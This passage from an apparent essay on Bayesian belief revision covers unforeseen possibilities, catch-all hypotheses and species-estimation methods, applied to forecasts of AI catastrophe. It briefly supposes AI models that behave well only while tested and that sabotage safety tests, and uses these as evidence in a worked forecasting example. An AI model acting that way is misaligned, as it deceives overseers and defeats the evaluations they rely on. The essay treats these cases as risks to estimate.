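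The remaining two arguments evaluate possible new credences using the person's old ones. In refinement, they support Conservatism, under which she keeps every old credence. In expansion, they again support only Anything Goes, because her old possibilities did not cover everything.

Pettigrew considers Conservatism too strict. Suppose you give 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then discover that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You had divided your credence equally because you knew nothing about how common each position was, so you might reasonably divide it equally again, giving 1/4 to each of the four. This doubles the ratio of "liberal" to "conservative". The example is a weaker counterexample than the film, because it depends on treating ordoliberals as a category on a par with conservatives. Pettigrew defends this by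 arguing that political categories have no fixed hierarchy. Even so, the forecaster should not double her credence in takeover merely because a colleague has named two kinds of it.

Pettigrew concludes that a person's old credences constrain her only while she still accepts them as her own view. Learning of a new possibility may reveal a flaw in them, which can lead her to abandon some. On her old credences, the forecaster would pay £0.80 for a bet that pays £1 if the outcome is good, £0.12 for the same bet on takeover and £0.08 for the same bet on misuse. The three bets cost her £1 in total, and she gets it back if any of the three outcomes happens. If the gradual loss of influence happens instead, she loses the £1, so she can lose money but never gain any. She therefore has a reason to lower at least one of her credences, but the possible loss doesn't determine which one.

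A new possibility usually affects only a small part of a person's view. If you realise that Jan might be a leftist, you may reconsider the other political labels, but not how many white rhinos survive in the wild. According to Pettigrew, people tend to abandon their old credences when they realise that they would have arrived at different ones had they known of the possibility from the start. Pettigrew offers this as a description, but it is also a useful check on whether to keep the old credences.

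Schipper's 2025 note on confidence in the prior considers someone who slightly doubts her credences before she becomes aware of anything new. She has some confidence in each of several sets of credences and acts on the one she trusts most. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in a view that gives some proposition a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent confident in a view that gives it 2/3. She then becomes aware of a new proposition. Each view must be extended to cover it, and the ratio rule does not determine how. If she can extend the first view in ten equally plausible ways, each gets 9 per cent of her confidence. If she sees only one way to extend the second, that extension keeps 10 per cent and becomes the view she trusts most. Her probability for the original proposition then jumps from 1/2 to 2/3, even though she has applied the ratio rule both to each view and to her confidence in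 them.

The jump depends on her acting on a single view. If she averaged the two views, weighted by her confidence in each, she would give the proposition about 0.52 both before and after. Schipper acknowledges that picking the most probable view is not fully Bayesian. Regardless of the procedure, a person whose list of possibilities has proved incomplete has less reason to trust the ratios she based on it. Schipper expects the rule to work better for ordinary discoveries than for transformative ones, which change how a person sees the whole subject.

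### Experiments with unforeseen prizes and colours

*Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on whether people keep their old ratios when a new possibility appears. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. The participants did not know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize and were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a hidden second urn, drew one ball from it to reveal a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied its 15 balls into the first urn. The participants then estimated the probabilities again.

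Someone who had judged the proportions exactly would have moved from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, with 0.20 for the new prize. The ratio should stay at 2:3 because adding new balls does not change the number of old ones.

To avoid deceiving anyone, the experimenters used two conditions. They told some participants that the urn contained "two and only two prizes" and gave no hint of a change, but based their first-round payment on the original urn. They warned the others that they might add new balls, which could affect their first-round payment.

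On average, participants lowered their estimates for the old prizes by 0.075 to 0.136 but barely changed the ratio between those estimates. In slides for a 2023 conference, Becker and colleagues reported average changes in the ratio of −0.039 to 0.016 across the four combinations of condition and prize. A statistical test showed no systematic departure from the rule in three of the four. It did show one for the high prize with a warning, where 61 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, though mostly by very little.

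Only 68 of the 343 people whose ratios could be compared kept them exactly the same. The rest raised or lowered them by amounts that roughly cancelled out in the averages. The experiment is good evidence that people have no strong bias in either direction, but weaker evidence that individuals follow the rule.

Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants gave estimates that added up to exactly 1, leaving no probability for a prize they had not seen. So did 182 of the 193 who had been warned about new balls.

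The second experiment made surprises easier to anticipate. At the University of Warwick, 174 people each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. Each urn held 100 marbles in two, three or four colours, and participants did not know how many colours to expect. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles the urn held of each colour they had seen, and how many it held in colours they had not yet seen. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between the old colours did not change significantly in any of nine tests, after correction for multiple testing. Many participants had left their old estimates unchanged, possibly because a button let them re-enter their previous answers.

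Asking directly about unseen colours made a difference. People's average estimate for these colours fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws. Starting with a four-colour urn rather than a two-colour one did not make people expect more new colours in later urns.

Both experiments used surprises that should have left the old ratios alone, so a participant who never considered changing them would look the same as one who had reasoned correctly. Becker and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, when they registered a follow-up in which the proportions in the urns could change. The published version of the research, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that people kept their ratios when the new situation retained parts of the old one. When a change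 of regime was possible, they eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. Forecasters may likewise go on using old ratios for some time after the reasons for them have gone.

### A model that behaves well only while tested

Suppose the forecaster based her credences of 0.80 in a good outcome, 0.12 in takeover and 0.08 in misuse partly on safety tests in which AI models had behaved well. Before the tests, these credences were in the ratio 5:3:1. She thought such results had a probability of 0.8 if the world was heading for a good outcome, 0.2 if for takeover and 0.4 if for misuse. She chose 0.4 for misuse because she thought a model willing to help with an attack would often reveal this in testing. Multiplying 5, 3 and 1 by these probabilities gives 4, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum gives her published credences.

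She had not considered that a model might behave well only while people are testing it. She now estimates that such a model would be present in half of the cases that lead to takeover, one sixth of those that lead to misuse, and almost none of those that lead to a good outcome, and that it would certainly pass the tests. The probability of good test results is now 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 given takeover and, by the same calculation, 0.5 given misuse.

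| | Good outcome | Takeover | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the tests | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Probability of good test results, as first judged | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Published credence | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the same results, with the new idea | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Revised credence | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The test results supported her estimate of a good outcome, and they are now weaker evidence for it. Her estimate of misuse was based on what people might do with AI, and the new idea hardly weakens that reasoning. The ratio of good outcome to misuse therefore falls from 10:1 to 8:1. The ratio of takeover to misuse rises even more, from 1.5:1 to 3.6:1, and her total risk rises from 0.20 to about 0.37.

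This is a refinement, because she has only split her old outcomes according to whether such a model exists. Bradley's version of the rule and Pettigrew's Conservatism would both have kept her probabilities at 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. But she had arrived at those figures by assuming, without realizing it, that models behave the same way in and out of tests. She has no new test results and has only corrected her reading of the old ones.

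### A test for keeping a ratio

The same calculation provides a test that the forecaster can apply to any pair of old possibilities, A and B. Let E be the evidence she has used so far and P₀ her credences before she had it. Her present ratio is

P(A) / P(B) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × [P₀(E | A) / P₀(E | B)].

The forecaster should ask what each bracket would have been if she had known of the new possibility from the start. If the product of the brackets is the same, she keeps the ratio of A to B. Otherwise, she uses the new product. This turns Pettigrew's description into a procedure and catches the cases where the evidential irrelevance condition gives the wrong answer.

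In the surprise party example, the second bracket changes because a secret visit is much less surprising between friends who might be planning a party. In the example of the singer in the shower, the first bracket changes when comparing the landlord with "a tenant", since there may be two tenants, but not when comparing the landlord with Bob. In the coin example, neither bracket changes when comparing heads with tails, because the coin is still fair.

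The test requires judgment. It works only if the forecaster can say what her credences were based on, so she needs to record her reasons as well as her categories. It applies to each pair of hypotheses separately, so a new idea can change one ratio without changing another.

When she applies the test to the gradual loss of influence, she may well be able to keep takeover and misuse at 3:2. If she concludes that people will hand over control so readily that no system needs to seize it, that would justify lowering the ratio to 5:4. She might equally conclude that AI systems that already run much of the economy could take over more easily, in which case the ratio should rise.

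## Catch-all hypotheses and probability held back in advance

The forecaster could also prepare for scenarios nobody has described yet by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to her list. The probability she gives it is the catch-all probability, written τ. If someone later described a new scenario, she could take that scenario's probability out of τ.

### Drawing on a reserve

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) trace the idea of a catch-all hypothesis to the philosopher Abner Shimony. In 1970 Shimony proposed that scientists assign probabilities only to hypotheses that someone has seriously put forward, and add others as people propose them. Scientists would include a catch-all to represent all the remaining hypotheses and to show that they were keeping an open mind. Shimony advised them not to assign it a probability, because scientists calculate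 probabilities only within the limits of a particular investigation.

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman described a catch-all hypothesis that "serves as a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories". When a new theory arrived, it would be "shaven off" from the catch-all, so scientists would not have to change the probabilities of the older theories.

Suppose the forecaster sets τ at 0.10. She now treats 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 as her credences given that one of the three listed outcomes happens, and multiplies each by 0.90 to make room for the catch-all. Then her colleague describes the gradual loss of influence, and she assigns it 0.06. She takes this from the catch-all, which lowers τ to 0.04 and leaves her other credences unchanged.

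| | Good outcome | Takeover | Misuse | Gradual loss of influence | Something else (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | not on the list | none |
| With a reserve | 0.72 | 0.108 | 0.072 | not on the list | 0.10 |
| After the colleague's scenario | 0.72 | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

By holding a reserve, she scaled down her old credences before the new scenario appeared. The new scenario also counts as a refinement, since it splits "something else" into two parts. This works only if her old outcomes did not already cover the scenario. If "good outcome" covered it, she must take the scenario's probability from that outcome's 0.72.

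Earman's first complaint about shaving off was that later theories get smaller and smaller initial probabilities, until a new theory has hardly any chance. If the forecaster gives each new scenario 60 per cent of what is left in the catch-all, the first gets 0.06, the second 0.024, the third about 0.01 and the fourth about 0.004. The fourth might be as plausible as the first, but it gets a lower probability because she heard of it later. His second complaint was that shaving off does not describe scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory changes the whole set of possibilities.

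### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned the catch-all into a formal method, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their model, a hypothesis is a claim about how probable various observations are, and its likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The catch-all contains every hypothesis that nobody has yet formulated. Since "none of the above" is all we can say about its content, they see no sensible way to give it a definite prior or likelihood.

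They offer two versions of the method. In the vocal version, a person writes symbols in place of the missing numbers. The prior of the catch-all is τ, and its likelihood for evidence E is x(E). Let p(H) be the probability of a listed hypothesis H on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Its overall prior is then

P(H) = (1 − τ) p(H).

The probability of the evidence includes a contribution from the catch-all:

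P(E) = (1 − τ) × [the sum of p(H) P(E | H) over all listed hypotheses] + τ x(E).

By the usual rule for conditioning, the probability of H after the evidence is

P(H | E) = (1 − τ) p(H) P(E | H) / P(E).

Nobody can calculate this number, because it contains both τ and x(E). But both unknowns cancel when we compare two listed hypotheses, A and B:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [p(A) P(E | A)] / [p(B) P(E | B)].

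When someone formulates a new hypothesis N, the old catch-all splits into N and a smaller catch-all, so that

τ(old) = P(N) + τ(new).

In the silent version, the person leaves out both symbols and states every probability assuming that one of the listed hypotheses is true. When she adds a new hypothesis, she scales down the others by the ratio rule. If the forecaster reported only her listed outcomes, her probabilities would change from 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 to 0.75, 0.1125 and 0.075, with 0.0625 for the gradual loss of influence. These are the figures in the last row of the table divided by 0.96, so the two versions are consistent.

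Wenmackers and Romeijn answer Earman's first complaint by leaving τ without a value. A person can imagine τ as close to 1 as she likes, so it never runs out. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, point out that if τ has no definite value, it is unclear whether taking probability from it limits what a person may give to new hypotheses at all. The forecaster can't use this answer anyway, because she wants to publish numbers.

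### Five infected dishes

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the method with a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. She orders five dishes and checks each with a test strip for salmonella. She assumes that the strips are perfectly accurate, that a dish from a clean kitchen has a 1 per cent chance of being infected, and that a dish from a dirty kitchen has a 20 per cent chance. All five tests are positive.

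The probability of this result is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a dirty one. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, a dirty kitchen is now more than three million times as likely as a clean one. Yet even a dirty kitchen would produce five positives out of five only once in 3,125 visits. She wonders whether her list is missing a hypothesis, and realises that the strips may have been contaminated. If they were, every test would be positive whether or not the dish was infected, so the likelihood of this new hypothesis is 1.

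| | Clean kitchen | Dirty kitchen | Contaminated strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one positive test | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability of five out of five | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| After the tests, with two hypotheses equally likely at first | 0.0000003 | 0.9999997 | not on the list |
| After the tests, with three hypotheses equally likely at first | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips are 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as likely as a dirty kitchen. The five results had seemed like overwhelming evidence about the kitchen, but they now provide almost none, because contaminated strips would give the same results in any kitchen.

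The inspector reaches this conclusion without ordering another dish. Standard Bayesian theory can't account for that step, because she has already conditioned on the five results and conditioning on them again changes nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. In the vocal version, she works out what prior she would have given to contaminated strips before the tests, perhaps by finding out how often strips are contaminated. Then she updates on the evidence from the start, with all three hypotheses included.

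Equal priors set the new hypothesis's probability high. As Sterkenburg and de Heide's analysis implies, she could have given it a third of her probability only if τ had been larger than a third. Suppose she had held back just 0.01 for "something else" and now gives half of that to contaminated strips. Contaminated strips are still about 32 times as likely as a dirty kitchen, because 0.005 × 1 is about 32 times 0.495 × 0.00032.

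In the silent version she does not have to go back to the priors, so she could decide after the tests that contaminated strips have a probability of one half. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that this leaves her so much freedom that the old evidence may have no influence. They therefore recommend a hybrid, in which a person is silent about the catch-all most of the time and uses the vocal version whenever her list of hypotheses changes.

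### The odds against everything else

The main difficulty with catch-alls is that we don't know how probable they make the evidence. Before the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she has held back 0.01 for "something else", and all five tests are positive. If the unlisted hypotheses would never produce five positives, so that x(E) = 0, the probability that the kitchen is dirty is almost 100 per cent. If they would always produce them, so that x(E) = 1, it is 1.6 per cent. She can't choose between these values because she doesn't know which hypotheses the catch-all contains. She can work out from her evidence that the ratio of dirty to clean is 3.2 million to one, but not how likely the kitchen is to be dirty.

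The statistician George Barnard put this objection to Leonard Savage in a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962). Barnard argued that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list is complete, and that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage replied that we can always complete the list by adding "something else", which usually has a very small probability. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given the hypothesis "something else". He said that we do not know this probability and cannot do the calculation without it.

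Savage had already conceded that such likelihoods would be "particularly vague". He gave the example of measuring the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal that might turn straight into vapour without melting, or soften gradually as glass does. A thermometer reading can still support one melting point over another if we assume californium has one. Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, took the same approach, which is an early form of the silent version. He would give all the unlisted hypotheses a combined probability ε and state his results on the assumption that they are false. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter, which usually stands for a small quantity, "has an emotional significance".

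Barnard also asked what such a result means to anyone else. Suppose he considers one set of alternatives and concludes that a penny has a probability of a third of being unbiased, then reaches the same figure for a second penny using a different set. Lindley said that a third means the same thing in both cases and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that this would be right only if Lindley knew that the condition was true, which he did not. The statistician E. S. Pearson suggested drily that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

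Barnard's objection is stronger against forecasts of AI risk than against many scientific uses of probability. A scientist comparing two theories may need only the ratio of their probabilities. A forecaster estimating total risk has to compare catastrophe with everything else that could happen, including possibilities nobody has listed. Two forecasters who both publish 0.20 may have worked from different lists, in which case their agreement means little. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method gives probabilities only on the supposition that the truth is on the list. To give an absolute figure, the forecaster has to put a number on τ and say something about what the catch-all contains.

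### Whether a catch-all is worse than other hypotheses

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the forecaster may be able to do both. Critics argue that because we do not know a catch-all's content, we cannot tell how it relates to our evidence and so have no basis for giving it a probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability". De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a hypothesis without knowing its content.

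Her main example is a person who receives a wrapped book and has thought only of novels and poetry collections. If the book is from a friend who loves experimental literature, the person has good reason to think it is probably something else. Physicists have a similar reason to doubt that any current theory is final, because they know how many earlier theories their predecessors abandoned. In both cases, the evidence supports "none of the above" without indicating what the new possibility is.

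De Canson adds that many ordinary hypotheses have the same supposed defects. Someone with no training in physics may have heard of supersymmetry and quantum gravity but understand them no better than "some other theory". The person with the wrapped book may find it easier to judge the probability that it is something unusual than the probability that it is a novel. If we refused to assign probabilities whenever the evidence was hard to interpret, we could assign very few.

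In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (2022), Romanovskiy argues against giving a catch-all hypothesis either a definite prior or a definite likelihood. He rejects the arguments that a rational person must always include a catch-all, but for anyone who wants to include one, he prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's method.

De Canson's examples answer the objection about the prior better than the one about the likelihood. Knowing her friend's taste helps the recipient decide how probable "something else" is, but not how heavy such a book would be, so she would not know what to conclude if the parcel weighed three kilograms. Similarly, a forecaster may find a reasonable value for τ in the record of scenarios that forecasters once missed, but when an AI company reports a new incident, she will struggle to say how probable it was under outcomes she has not conceived.

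### How false newcomers can crowd out the truth

If an ordinary Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, then with probability 1 her predictions will approach the true probabilities as she collects more data. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, provided that the number of new hypotheses is finite. If people never stop proposing them, she may not have it.

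The failure is clearest in the silent version. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, and this hypothesis is already on the list. Someone repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to be tails, and nothing prevents her from giving each one a probability of 0.2. Every time she does, her probability for tails is at least 0.2, when the true value is 0.1.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this can happen even with a limited catch-all, where the person can give only so much prior probability to newcomers. Suppose again that a coin is fair and that the true hypothesis is on the list. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis on which exactly those 20 results were certain and the next toss will probably be heads. The fair-coin hypothesis gave that sequence a probability of about one in a million. Even if the newcomer gets a prior of only one in ten thousand,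 it comes out more than a hundred times as likely as the fair coin. After a longer run of tosses, someone can do the same with an even smaller prior, and this can be repeated indefinitely. The problem is the opposite of the one Earman feared, which was that new theories would get too little probability.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair stops new hypotheses from getting credit for old evidence. They treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the forecaster did. It therefore joins the list with only its prior probability, which she takes from a limited catch-all. They prove that with this change her predictions for the next observation approach the true probabilities, whatever new hypotheses people propose. Whether the same holds for her predictions about the whole future is still open.

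The repair removes the feature that made open-minded Bayesianism attractive. If the food inspector gives contaminated strips a prior of 1 per cent, their probability is still 1 per cent after she accounts for the five positive tests. She would need three more positives before contaminated strips became more likely than not. That seems too strict, because contaminated strips are an ordinary hazard that she could have listed before her visit. The coin hypothesis is different because someone copied it from the results. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 tosses, so if she had considered beforehand whether this particular one was predetermined, she would have given that a prior far smaller than one in ten thousand.

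Forecasters seldom have the long run of similar observations that these theorems assume. But the coin example still matters to them because people often build AI scenarios around recent incidents. A scenario written after last year's incidents deserves little credit for fitting them in every detail. When a forecaster estimates the prior she would have given that scenario before the incidents, she should lower it to account for those details.

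### An unknown with a probability and a utility

Karni and Vierø's original model did not allow for a catch-all, so a person in it never expects to discover anything new. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence meaning "none of the above" to the possible consequences of an act.

The regulator who oversees drilling and shipping had two consequences in mind, harm and no harm, which gave her four states. Adding "none of the above" as a third consequence gives her nine. She can describe four of them fully. In the other five, at least one activity leads to something she has not conceived. If she then learns that an activity can end in disaster, she has four consequences, including a new and narrower "none of the above". That gives her sixteen states, nine of which she can describe fully.

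Karni and Vierø derive two rules for the ratios between her probabilities after such a discovery. As in their first model, the ratios stay the same among the states she could already describe fully. The second rule covers the states she could describe only in part. Suppose that in one such state only shipping has an unknown consequence, that in another only drilling does, and that the other activity does no harm in either case. She thought the first state twice as likely as the second. Each state now splits in two, depending on whether the unknown consequence is the disaster or something still unknown. The two new states from the first must together remain twice as likely as the two from the second.

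Neither rule determines how much probability should remain for the unknown after the discovery. Karni and Vierø leave this open because discoveries can affect it in different ways. When explorers found unsuspected regions of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found. The discoveries of relativity and the structure of DNA answered some questions but raised many others, and scientists could reasonably conclude that they were more ignorant than they had thought. In the model, a person's "sense of ignorance" may therefore shrink, grow or stay the same. If it never shrinks, she must think there will always be more to discover.

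When the forecaster took 0.06 out of her catch-all for the gradual loss of influence, she let the catch-all shrink from 0.10 to 0.04. She might instead decide that if she had missed something that important, she has probably missed more, and raise τ to 0.12. The three original outcomes would then share 1 − 0.06 − 0.12 = 0.82, and their probabilities would fall to 0.656, 0.098 and 0.066. This deals with Earman's complaint about later theories, because she can refill the reserve, but it does change her credences in the original outcomes.

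The second new element in the model is a utility for the unknown, which measures how good or bad a person expects it to be. Karni and Vierø infer utilities from choices between bets, which must be possible to settle. A bet can therefore offer "whatever new thing is discovered" as a prize only in states where something new is discovered. A person's willingness to accept such a bet shows whether she regards the unknown with fear or excitement.

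They give the example of a captain who wants to sail from Spain to India. The familiar route round the Cape of Good Hope ends in either a safe arrival or a sinking. Sailing west, which nobody has tried, could also end in something unforeseen. Suppose a safe arrival is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0, and the captain has a 0.7 chance of arriving by the Cape. If she sails west, the chances are 0.5 for arriving, 0.2 for sinking and 0.3 for something unforeseen. If u is the utility of the unforeseen outcome, the western route is worth 0.5 + 0.3u, which is more than 0.7 only if u is greater than two thirds. A captain who dreads the unknown will therefore choose the Cape, even if she agrees on every probability with a captain who sails west.

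### Shackle's measure of surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought it was a mistake to give the unknown any probability at all. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, recommends Shackle's alternative to risk analysts, who have faced the problem for decades. In 1981 two of them, Kaplan and Garrick, imagined a critic who would never trust a risk analysis, however careful, because of the scenarios the analysts had not thought of. They answered by adding a category for all the scenarios left out.

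Shackle, too, would put a "residual hypothesis" on the list. But he called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that adding one solves the problem, because nobody can know what probability to give it. Instead of probability, he used potential surprise, which is how surprised a person would expect to be if something happened. It ranges from none to the surprise she would feel at something she considers impossible. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so several rival outcomes can all be completely unsurprising.

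The forecaster could say that neither a good outcome nor "something else" would surprise her, that a takeover would surprise her somewhat, and that catastrophic misuse would surprise her a little more. When her colleague describes the gradual loss of influence, she gives it its own degree of surprise and leaves the others unchanged. She doesn't hold probability in reserve for new hypotheses, so she can't have reserved too little.

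Shackle also distrusted complete lists because some decisions create possibilities that did not exist before. In Derbyshire's example, central banks restrict a risky financial practice, financial institutions look for ways around the rules, and the risk returns in a form the regulators could not have listed. A catch-all hypothesis can in principle cover such cases, but including them makes its probability even harder to estimate.

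A forecaster who uses potential surprise doesn't need the missing number, but she can't do the calculations that require it. She can't add up her degrees of surprise to get a total risk, or tell a government which of two policies is safer if each might lead to several catastrophes, none of them surprising. Shackle's measure suits someone who wants to know which outcomes to prepare for, but weighing a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it requires knowing at least roughly how likely it is.

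### Total risk with a reserve

To calculate her total risk, the forecaster needs one more number besides τ. Let q be the share of the catch-all that is catastrophic, or in other words the probability of a catastrophe if none of her listed outcomes happens. The listed outcomes have a probability of 1 − τ between them, and if one of them happens, the chance that it is a catastrophe is still 0.20. The catch-all has a probability of τ, and a share q of that is catastrophic. Adding the two parts gives

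total risk = 0.20(1 − τ) + qτ.

With τ = 0.10, this is 0.18 + 0.10q.

| Share of the catch-all that is catastrophic (q) | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.28 |

We can also write the formula as 0.20 + τ(q − 0.20). Holding back probability therefore raises her total risk only if she thinks the unlisted outcomes are more dangerous on average than the listed ones. If she thinks they are equally dangerous, her total stays at 0.20 for any value of τ. A forecaster who says her estimate is too low because her list is incomplete is making an assumption about q as well as τ. The number q plays a similar role to Karni and Vierø's utility of the unknown. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, the utility of "something else" is 1 − q.

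The reserve kept her old credences steady when she heard about the gradual loss of influence, but may not have kept her total risk steady. Her total is now 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.04q′, where q′ is the catastrophic share of the smaller catch-all. If q had been 0.80, her total was 0.26, and it stays there if she now sets q′ at 0.50. If q had been 0.50, her total was 0.23, and it must now rise to at least 0.24, because she had allowed only 0.05 for all the catastrophes she had not thought of and has now assigned 0.06 to one of them.

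The reserve can also be too small for a new scenario. If she decided that the gradual loss of influence deserved 0.15 and her catch-all held only 0.10, she would have to take at least 0.05 from her old credences. The ratio rule and its exceptions would apply to those credences as before.

A catch-all lets her learn from evidence that her list is wrong. Without one, an observation with a one-in-a-thousand chance under each of her three outcomes left her credences unchanged. Suppose she sets τ at 0.10 and judges that the observation had an even chance if something else was going on. The listed outcomes contribute 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009 to the observation's probability, and the catch-all contributes 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. Her probability for "something else" rises from 0.10 to about 0.98. The even chance is a guess, but any likelihood above about 0.01 would have made the catch-all more probable than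 all her listed outcomes together.

The guess matters more when the evidence is less dramatic, as most evidence is. Suppose the company catches one of its models sabotaging a safety test, which she thought had a probability of 0.6 if the world was heading for a takeover and 0.2 otherwise. With the reserve in place, her credence in takeover after the incident is 0.29 if the incident was impossible under the catch-all and 0.20 if it was certain. Takeover is 4.5 times as likely as misuse in either case, so she can publish that ratio with more confidence than either credence.

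All these results depend on setting τ to 0.10, a value she picked for convenience. She could instead base τ on how often forecasters have had to add hypotheses to their lists in the past. She has reason not to rely on intuition alone, because people tend to give too little probability to "everything else".

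## Estimating the probability of the unconceived from past discoveries

To base τ on past discoveries, the forecaster needs to convert a record of them into a probability that something is still missing. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate their chance of finding a species they haven't seen, and statisticians have a method for it.

### Species seen only once

Suppose an ecologist nets 20 butterflies in a meadow. Ten belong to one species, five to another and two to a third. Each of the last three is the only one of its species, for six species in all. If she took the proportions in her catch as the probabilities for her next butterfly, they would add up to 1 and leave no chance of a new species. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the probability she has overlooked as the "missing" mass.

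*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Their solution, the Good–Turing estimator, is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

The ecologist saw three species exactly once in 20 observations, so she estimates a 3/20 = 0.15 chance that her next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't seen.

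To see why this works, imagine she had caught the same 20 butterflies in a random order. The last one would be new to her only if no other butterfly in the catch belonged to its species. That is true of three of the 20, so the chance is 3/20. This is the chance for the 20th butterfly, not the 21st, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

Good and Toulmin extended the method to forecast how many new species a further search would find. To predict how many she would find among another 20 butterflies, she takes the number of species she saw once, subtracts the number she saw twice, adds the number she saw three times, and so on. This gives 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 new species. Biologists similarly use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

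The estimator can be unreliable for rare events. If the ecologist saw every species at least twice, the estimate is zero, whether the true chance of a new species is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, without some assumption about how common the various kinds are, no estimator can guarantee that the ratio of its estimate to the true missing mass will approach 1 as the sample grows.

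### Zabell's rule for unknown species

*Predicting the Unpredictable*, by the statistician Sandy Zabell (1992), treats the problem as one of rational belief. A Bayesian would normally start with a probability for each species, but the ecologist cannot list species she has never heard of. Drawing on work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, Zabell suggested that she instead assign probabilities to the ways her observations might fall into groups. For example, she can estimate the probability that the first and third butterflies will be the same species and the second a different one, without naming any species. Zabell assumed that the probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on the order in which she caught the butterflies.

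The simplest family of rules that satisfies this assumption has one adjustable number, θ. After n observations, the probabilities for the next one are

P(a new kind) = θ / (n + θ),

P(a kind already seen m times) = m / (n + θ).

With θ = 1, the ecologist puts the chance of a new species at 1/21, or about 0.05. With θ = 5, she puts it at 5/25 = 0.20. She could also set θ to about 2.5, the value at which she would expect six species among 20 butterflies. That gives 0.11, fairly close to the Good–Turing estimate.

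Once she has fixed θ, this rule makes the chance of something new fall steadily with every observation, however many new species she has found. Zabell later studied a more flexible version that also takes account of k, the number of kinds found so far:

P(a new kind) = (θ + αk) / (n + θ), where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ = 1 and α = 0.3. The chance that the 21st butterfly belongs to a new species is then 2.8/21, or about 0.133. If it does, the chance for the 22nd rises to 3.1/22, or about 0.141. If it belongs to a known species, the chance falls to about 0.127. Karni and Vierø left open whether a discovery should make a person feel more or less ignorant. Under this rule, the discovery in this example should make them feel more ignorant. The forecaster could use the rule to justify raising τ after her colleague surprised her, but she would first have to choose θ and α, and she lacks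 the long series of observations that would help her do so.

### Counting the risks in the MIT repository

The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the closest thing AI forecasters have to an ecologist's records. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for published frameworks that classify the risks of AI, copied out every risk each one listed, and sorted the risks into broad domains and narrower subdomains (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). We can treat each framework as a sample and each category of risk as a species.

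The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives rounded figures for every version so far.

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added | Risks per new framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

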